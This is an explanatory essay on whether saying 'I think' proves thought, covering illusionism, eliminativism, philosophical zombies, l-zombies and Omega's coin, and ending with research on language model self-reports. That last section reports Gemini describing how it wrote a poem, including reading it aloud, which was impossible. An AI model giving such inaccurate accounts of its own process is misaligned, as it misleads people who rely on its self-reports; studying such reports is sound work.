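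Kammerer argues that two of the leading theories fail. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano thinks that the brain has a model of its own attention, which represents a complicated process as a simple relation of awareness. The philosopher Derk Pereboom has explored the possibility that introspection always represents our states as having a qualitative nature that they lack. Both theories might explain why we *believe* that we are conscious, but they don't obviously explain why people have such trouble even making sense of the suggestion that they are not.

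Kammerer proposes, as Frankish summarizes it in *Not Disillusioned*, that we are born with a simple theory of how minds work. According to this theory, to have an illusory experience of something is to be affected just as we would be if it were there, when it isn't. A woman can have an illusory experience of a burglar in this sense, because she can be affected as if a burglar were there when there is none. But if she has an illusory experience of a pain, she must be affected just as she would be if she really had the pain, and on the inborn theory, being affected in that way *is* having the pain. The pain would then have to be both there and not there. Illusionism therefore seems contradictory to us, even if it is true, because our everyday idea of an illusion does not apply to experiences.

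This ingenious explanation would let illusionists say that their theory predicts its own implausibility. But a false theory can do the same. Someone who claims that lizards run the government can add that the lizards have trained us to dismiss the idea. Believers in felt qualities can also say, more simply, that illusionism seems absurd because it is absurd. So Kammerer's proposal weakens an objection to illusionism without giving us much reason to accept the theory.

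### What if there are no beliefs?

Illusionists deny that experiences have felt qualities, but they rely on judgments and other mental representations to explain why people think otherwise. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), the philosopher Paul Churchland argued for eliminative materialism, the more radical view that beliefs and desires as we ordinarily understand them probably don't exist.

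We might say that a woman took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Churchland holds that such explanations belong to a theory, usually called folk psychology. The theory is probably a bad one, Churchland argues, because it explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness or how a fielder runs to catch a ball, has made little progress since the ancient Greeks, and fits poorly with what scientists have learned about the brain. Chemists once explained burning by a substance called phlogiston. When they came to understand oxygen, they concluded that phlogiston did not exist, not that they had discovered what it really was. Churchland expected neuroscience to lead to the same conclusion about beliefs.

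Churchland's view is a more serious threat to the cogito than illusionism, because it would remove the beliefs that the argument from seeming relies on. But it would not by itself remove everything Descartes counted as thinking. Churchland's 1981 argument was about beliefs and desires, and someone could accept it and still say that people feel pain.

Many philosophers have objected that nobody can believe eliminativism without refuting it. Lynne Rudder Baker developed this objection in *Saving Belief* (1987), calling the danger "cognitive suicide". If there are no beliefs, Churchland does not believe his own theory. It seems he can't have good reasons to accept it either, since reasons for accepting something are reasons for believing it. He also can't sincerely assert it, because a sincere assertion expresses a belief. Without beliefs and intentions, it is unclear what makes the sentences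 in his paper mean anything.

Churchland had already answered a version of this charge by comparing it to a defense of vitalism, the old theory that living things are alive because they contain a vital spirit. A vitalist might say to a critic, "You claim that there is no vital spirit. But if that were true, you would be dead, and dead people can't make claims." The vitalist assumes that nobody can be alive without a vital spirit, which the critic denies. Churchland said his opponents likewise assume that sentences can have meaning only if they express beliefs, which is part of the theory he rejects.

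This shows that the charge of self-refutation is not a proof. "I have no beliefs" is not a contradiction, and it refutes itself only if we add that anyone who says it sincerely must believe it. Hintikka's "I do not exist" needs only the much weaker assumption that the speaker exists. But the comparison with vitalism also shows what Churchland still has to explain. Biologists can explain what makes someone alive by describing cells and metabolism, without a vital spirit. An eliminativist who denies that beliefs exist needs a comparable account of what it is to accept a claim, have a reason for it or make a mistake. Until he has one, it is hard to know what he wants us to do when he asks us to accept his theory.

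If he did produce such an account, it might be better to say that he had discovered what beliefs are. Physicists split the atom and went on calling it an atom, although the word means "uncuttable". Whether scientists keep an old word depends on how much of the old theory turns out to be right. So part of the dispute may eventually be about what to call something, but whether anything in the brain resembles beliefs closely enough to deserve the name remains a real question.

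Even if eliminativism were true, no one would falsely believe that he is thinking, because there would be no beliefs. The demon could no more deceive us than he could deceive a stone. At worst, the sentence "I am thinking" would be false whenever anyone said it, just as "phlogiston is escaping" was false whenever a chemist said it about a burning log.

A chemist who believed in phlogiston could still have said truly that something was going on that he called the escape of phlogiston. Perhaps I can likewise say that something is going on that I call thinking. "Something is going on" is safe, because accepting it, whatever accepting turns out to be, is something going on. But something is also going on in a stone, whose atoms are always moving. "That I call thinking" adds more, because a stone does not call anything anything. To keep that part, an eliminativist has to explain how a person can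 use a word for something, and what it is for her to take something to be the case. If he can, he has kept enough of what Descartes meant by thinking for the cogito to work, even if he insists on a different word.

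## What does saying "I think" prove to anyone else?

In Hintikka's example, Mark Twain could say anything at all to convince a doubter that he existed. Saying "I am thinking" would give her much weaker evidence that he thinks, because she only hears his voice, while he can notice his thinking as it happens.

### Descartes's talking machine

In Part V of the *Discourse on the method*, Descartes imagines machines that look and move like living things. He says we could not tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of an ape from a real ape, but a machine in human shape would be easier to detect. It might utter words that suited what someone did to it, such as asking what we wanted if we touched it in one place, or crying out that it was hurt if we touched it in another. But Descartes held that it could never arrange its words to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence,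 which even the dullest human being can do.

Descartes adds a test of action. A machine might do many things as well as we do or better, as a clock measures time more exactly than we can. But he thinks it would fail at others, because it needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action, while reason is a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion. He calls it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for a machine to have enough different parts to cope with everything in life. He also says that magpies and parrots can pronounce words, but not in a way that shows they understand them, whereas people born deaf and mute invent signs to make their thoughts known.

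Anyone who could build the machine that cries out when touched could make it say "I think, therefore I am" instead, so by Descartes's own standard the sentence alone is no evidence of thought. It matters whether the speaker can explain it, answer objections and then talk about something else. But passing these tests still gives us much less certainty than the cogito, because they are designed to expose machines that fail. Passing proves that the speaker thinks only if no machine could pass. Descartes believed that none could because he assumed that a machine needs a separate part for each task, but a programmable computer does very different tasks with the same parts. The whole conversation could also be an illusion produced by the demon.

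### The zombie's cogito

Philosophers have imagined a creature, called a zombie, that would pass any such test. It is physically indistinguishable from a human being and lives in a world with the same physical laws, but it "completely lacks consciousness" (*Are Zombies Logically Possible?*). It therefore says "I think, therefore I am" whenever its human counterpart does, and defends the claim just as well. David Chalmers imagines his own zombie twin writing chapter after chapter about the mysteries of consciousness and professing a love of deep greens and purples.

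Hardly anyone believes that zombies exist. Philosophers discuss them because, if zombies are possible, a complete physical description of the world leaves open whether anyone in it is conscious, and physicalism is false. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 35 of 191 specialists in the philosophy of mind said that zombies were possible, 91 said that they were conceivable but not possible, and 47 said that they were not conceivable.

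Whether the zombie is wrong to say "I think" depends on what believing requires. If it requires only the right activity in the brain, the zombie is right that it is thinking, and is wrong only if it adds that it is conscious. If believing requires consciousness, the zombie believes nothing, and its words, like those of Descartes's machine, express no belief.

A listener still cannot tell from the words "I think" whether the speaker is a zombie. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* treats this as a form of the problem of other minds, and answers it the way one would answer Russell's hypothesis that the world is five minutes old. There is no evidence that we live among zombies, and if we did, the laws that seem to link brain states with states of consciousness would have to be false. My belief that other people are conscious has served me well and fits everything else I believe, so I have no reason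 to give it up, and if it is true, it counts as knowledge.

This is a sensible standard for knowledge, though far lower than the one Descartes set himself. It also gives little weight to what people say about their minds. I believe that my neighbour is conscious mainly because she has a brain like mine that came about in the same way, and I would believe it even if she had never mentioned thinking. Her saying "I am thinking" would be further evidence if she were less likely to say it without consciousness, but a zombie, by definition, is exactly as likely to say it.

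### How do you know that you are not a zombie?

It seems absurd to ask whether you yourself are a zombie, by which the American philosopher Fred Dretske means a human-like creature that is not conscious of anything. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, he agrees that you know you are not one, but he finds it hard to explain *how* you know. He is not concerned with whether such creatures are possible.

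He begins with perception. Suppose you look in the fridge and see a bottle of beer. You know it is beer from how the bottle looks. But nothing about the bottle shows that you see it, since the bottle doesn't change when you close your eyes. You can feel the difference between glass and sandpaper, but you can't in the same way feel the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it.

Pain seems to provide a better answer, because zombies don't feel any. Dretske replies with an analogy, in which a "crock" is a rock that you see. There can be no crocks in a world where you are a zombie, so if you know that there is a crock in your garden, you know that you are not a zombie. But a crock looks like any other rock, so you could not discover that it was a crock by examining it. Dretske thinks that pain is awareness of some condition of the body, such as an injury. A zombie could have the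 same condition, which he calls "protopain", without being aware of it. He asks how you know that what you have is pain and not protopain.

The comparison with rocks is questionable, because an unseen rock is very like a seen one, but an injured knee that nobody feels does not seem at all like a pain. Dretske considers this reply, which takes pain to be the awareness itself rather than the thing we are aware of, and asks how we become aware of our awareness. He says that when he sees an ant, he does not also see himself seeing it. He accepts that he knows by introspection that he sees it, but he thinks this gives the method a name without explaining it.

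According to Dretske in *Knowing What You Think vs Knowing*, three-year-olds can tell us what they believe although they don't yet have a developed concept of belief. A small child is an authority on *what* she thinks without understanding *that* she thinks it. Oscar was in nearly the opposite position with his thoughts about water or twater.

Dretske does not accept the argument from seeming as an answer to him. If zombies have no beliefs, then anyone who believes that she is not a zombie is right. Dretske objects that this does not help if zombies have beliefs and lack only feelings, because believing that I have feelings does not make it true. He also denies that a belief counts as knowledge merely because it cannot be false, as in the case of the man who trusted his horoscope.

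### Awareness that lights itself

Ramm (2024), in *How to Know That You're Not a Zombie*, finds an answer in Advaita Vedanta, an Indian school of philosophy that holds that awareness is "self-luminous". Buddhists sometimes compare awareness to a lamp, which lights up the things around it and needs no second lamp to be seen. Ramm thinks that whenever we are aware of something, we are also aware of our awareness, much as we may be aware of an air conditioner humming in the background. He also thinks awareness has a feel of its own, different from any quality of the things we notice, such as the green of a leaf.

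He argues for this by elimination. We know directly that we are aware, but not by attending to our awareness, because anything we attend to becomes another object in front of us. So we must know it without attending to it. If awareness had no feel of its own, we would notice only things that could exist when nobody was aware of them, which is the problem Dretske raised with his bottle of beer.

Someone could deny that we know our own awareness directly. The philosophers of the Indian Bhāṭṭa Mīmāṃsā school thought that we infer it. Being aware of a thing lets me talk about it, remember it and act on it, so when I find that I can do this, I conclude that I was aware of it. Ramm answers that we can act on information without being conscious of it. In a well-known experiment, a visual illusion made a disc look larger than it was, but when people reached for it, their fingers opened to fit its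 real size.

Daniel Stoljar, in *Knowledge of Perception*, thinks the question is easier than this. He imagines watching his son do somersaults and asking himself whether he is doing so. Of course he would come to know that he is. According to Ramm, Stoljar holds that conscious seeing already provides all the evidence a person needs. Dretske had warned that "we can't do epistemology by stamping our feet". Ramm objects more specifically that such evidence helps only someone who already knows that she is consciously seeing the boy and not just detecting him as a zombie would.

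Ramm's own answer is open to the same complaint. A zombie could have a state that functioned like self-luminous awareness and be just as convinced that it was conscious. Ramm replies that he is acquainted with the feel of awareness and the zombie is not. He accepts that this is foot-stamping at a higher level, but he thinks it is an improvement because the feel of awareness does not seem to belong to something outside him, the way the redness of a tomato does.

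If awareness does have such a feel, Ramm has answered Dretske's question of how a conscious person knows that she is conscious. Descartes gave a similar answer to the critics in the Sixth Objections when he appealed to an inner awareness that always comes before reflection. But Ramm's answer would not help anyone convince a listener that she is conscious, because a zombie would give the same answer word for word.

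### Why do we say that we are conscious?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, thinks that the zombie's perfect imitation is a reason to reject the idea of zombies. He admits that they are easy to imagine at first, because we picture consciousness as a quiet listener who hears our thoughts and could disappear while the body went on walking and smiling. But a woman who turns her attention inward may think "I am aware of my awareness" and then say it aloud. She seems to have noticed something, and noticing it seems to have caused her to speak. If the listener disappeared, we would expect her to stop saying such things.

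Someone who believes that zombies are possible has to say that she would say "I am conscious" for purely physical reasons, even if she were not conscious. Consciousness would then exist, but something else in the brain would make us talk about it, and what we said would be true only by luck. Yudkowsky compares this with being given a black box that seems to do nothing. Its owner may conclude that it has no effects, forgetting that she can see it and could never have known about it otherwise. He concludes that whatever makes us say "I am conscious" should be consciousness itself. He expects this to turn out to be something physical, but he thinks that even Descartes's immaterial soul, which acts on the body, makes for a simpler theory than a consciousness that does nothing.

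Chalmers himself had noticed the difficulty and called it "at once delightful and disturbing". He answers, as he also does against illusionists, that experience itself can justify our beliefs about it, whatever caused them. His twin has no experiences, so the twin's identical claims are unjustified. Yudkowsky replies that the part of Chalmers that types his books is the same in both worlds, and has no better reason for what it writes than the twin does.

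This is a powerful objection to the view that consciousness has no physical effects. It does not apply to dualists who think consciousness does have such effects, and it does not explain how brain activity could feel like anything. Illusionists can accept it too, because they already hold that something in the brain makes us say we are conscious.

If Yudkowsky is right, the words "I am conscious" can be evidence for a listener who knows something about their source. Yudkowsky notes that a recording of Chalmers discussing consciousness is not conscious. But Chalmers's consciousness helped to shape the words it plays. A woman who hears a parrot say "I think" could likewise infer that the parrot had once lived with someone who thinks.

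### Programs that nobody runs

The mathematician Benja Fallenstein imagined something that lacks even the body a zombie has. An l-zombie (the "l" stands for "logical") is a human being who could have existed but doesn't. More precisely, it is a Turing machine, an idealized computer program, that would compute a person's thoughts and interactions with a simulated environment if anybody ran it. It is not conscious because nobody ever runs it. Fallenstein would not call a program an l-zombie if it could be conscious without being run.

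I can believe in ordinary zombies only if I think that everything going on in a human brain might not be enough for consciousness. I can believe in l-zombies if I think only that a computation has to take place before anyone can be conscious as a result, and that some possible people never exist. The second condition may be false, since every possible human brain may exist somewhere if the universe is infinite or there are enough other universes. Fallenstein thinks the evidence points that way but is not strong enough to make us certain.

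The program that would compute my thoughts would also compute my reasons for believing that I exist. If someone ran it, it would output "I have conscious experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie". If I therefore decide not to count my experiences as evidence that I physically exist, I should conclude that I almost certainly don't physically exist, because in a universe of limited size nearly all possible human experiences never happen.

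Our universe seems to follow simple laws, which would make it likelier than most, but I do not know all its laws, and my memories of seeing evidence for them could be false. One possible program starts with such memories already in place, as Russell's five-minute world does. Even if the laws are simple, my only evidence that they would produce *me* is that I exist, and I have just agreed not to use that.

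Fallenstein does not want to accept this conclusion and proposes that I should count my experiences as evidence after all. The l-zombies that reason as I do would then do the same. A great many of them would wrongly conclude "I think, therefore I am", but the people who actually exist would be right to conclude it, so every such thought that anybody actually experiences would be correct. Fallenstein provisionally endorses the cogito for this reason, but remains uneasy with the idea that a mathematical process could explain everything I say about being conscious and yet something extra would be needed for me to be conscious.

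This is an unusual defence of the cogito. Descartes tries to show a thinker that he cannot be mistaken, whereas Fallenstein accepts that the same reasoning leads l-zombies to a false conclusion, and relies on the fact that nobody is there to experience the mistake.

### Omega's coin

The defence depends on the l-zombies' mistakes being harmless, but Fallenstein describes a case where they do harm. It is a version of the counterfactual mugging, a decision theory puzzle about whether to accept a loss now because of what would have happened if a coin had landed the other way.

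Omega is an imaginary being who predicts people's choices accurately and never lies. It tosses a coin that has only a one in a thousand chance of landing heads, then tells you that it landed heads. You must now choose whether Omega will (A) create an artificial intelligence that is friendly to humanity or (B) destroy humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would choose in this situation. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have done the opposite of what it had predicted you would choose.

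| What you would choose on hearing "heads" | Coin lands heads (1 in 1,000) | Coin lands tails (999 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| A | friendly intelligence | humanity destroyed |
| B | humanity destroyed | friendly intelligence |

If you could decide beforehand what sort of person to be, you would want to be someone who chooses B, because humanity then survives 999 times in a thousand. But once Omega has told you that the coin landed heads, choosing B seems only to kill everyone.

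If the coin lands tails, nobody hears Omega say "heads", so the version of you who would have heard it is an l-zombie. Omega still decides what to do by predicting what that l-zombie would choose. If you reason "I think, therefore I am, therefore the coin landed heads, so I should choose A", the l-zombie would reason the same way, and humanity would die if the coin landed tails. Fallenstein argues that your mind, considered as a mathematical process, has no evidence about the coin, because the process is the same whichever way the coin lands. It has to make one choice for both cases, and the better choice is B.

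In a harder version, Omega threw the coin a million years ago and would also have turned Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. You have always known that Alpha Centauri is not purple, so you never had a reason to become someone who chooses B. Fallenstein once thought you should therefore choose A, but came to think B is probably right here too. If the coin had landed tails, you would not be conscious, but what you would have chosen would still have affected the world.

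Fallenstein still accepts the cogito as a guide to what is true. On this view, anyone who actually hears Omega's announcement is living in the world where the coin landed heads, so the right response is to choose B and be deeply sad about it. Many people will find it hard to accept this separation between what a person should believe and what she should do. Someone who chooses A can say that she knows how the coin landed, and that B would kill real people for the sake of something that never happened. Fallenstein would answer that, before the coin is thrown, a person who reasons like that can expect to doom humanity 999 times out of a thousand. They disagree about whether to judge a choice by what it brings about now or by the results of being someone who would make it.

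### Does an l-zombie say anything?

Several readers objected to Fallenstein's description of l-zombies as saying and concluding things. A program has to run before it can do anything, and if it runs it is no longer an l-zombie. One reader compared an l-zombie to a calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9, even if we are sure that it works perfectly. Another said the description confuses two imaginary situations. We imagine someone running the program to find out what it says, but we go back to the situation in which nobody runs it to find out whether it is conscious. In the first situation the program would be right to say that it was conscious, and in the second it says nothing, so in neither does it wrongly say that it is conscious.

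Fallenstein's defenders replied that a program can have a definite output even if nobody runs it, just as pi has a googolth digit even if nobody calculates it. That is true, but it means only that the program *would* say "I think, therefore I am" if someone ran it. A man who would have confessed if the police had questioned him has not confessed. So the readers are right that an l-zombie makes no mistake, because, like a stone, it draws no conclusions. This improves on Fallenstein's defence of the cogito, because there are no false conclusions to excuse.

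It does not rule out Omega, who needs to know only what the l-zombie would choose. Some readers doubted that Omega could find this out without running the program, since working through every step of a program in your head is in effect running it. Fallenstein answered that Omega could use other evidence, such as what someone has written about the puzzle. Another reader pointed out that if a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, we can guess its output for 10,000 without running it on that number.

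If Omega has to run the program to make its prediction, a conscious thinker hears "heads" however the coin lands, and you might be that thinker. You could still be certain that you were thinking, but you could no longer infer how the coin had landed.

Fallenstein admitted having no rule for deciding when a physical process counts as running a program. This gap is serious because one can interpret the jostling molecules in a cup of hot tea as carrying out the steps of any program. If that counted as running the program, there would be no l-zombies.

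### Reports by language models

Chatbots can now do much of what Descartes's test of conversation requires, but they learned to talk from human writing, which includes many descriptions of inner life. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini how it had written a poem, and its reply included reading the poem aloud several times, which was impossible. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Gemini met this standard when it correctly inferred, from a sentence it had just written, whether the randomness of its output was set high or low. But an outsider could have inferred this from the sentence too.

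Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out this kind of inference. He planted activity patterns associated with particular words in Anthropic's models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and identified it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, the released models never reported one. Lindsey does not claim that the models have subjective experience.

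Stevan Harnad objects in *Doing and Feeling* that many mechanisms, from burglar alarms to chatbots, monitor their own states without feeling anything. He is right that monitoring does not establish feeling. But Lindsey's experiment does trace some of the reports to the states they describe, which nobody could do from the reports alone.
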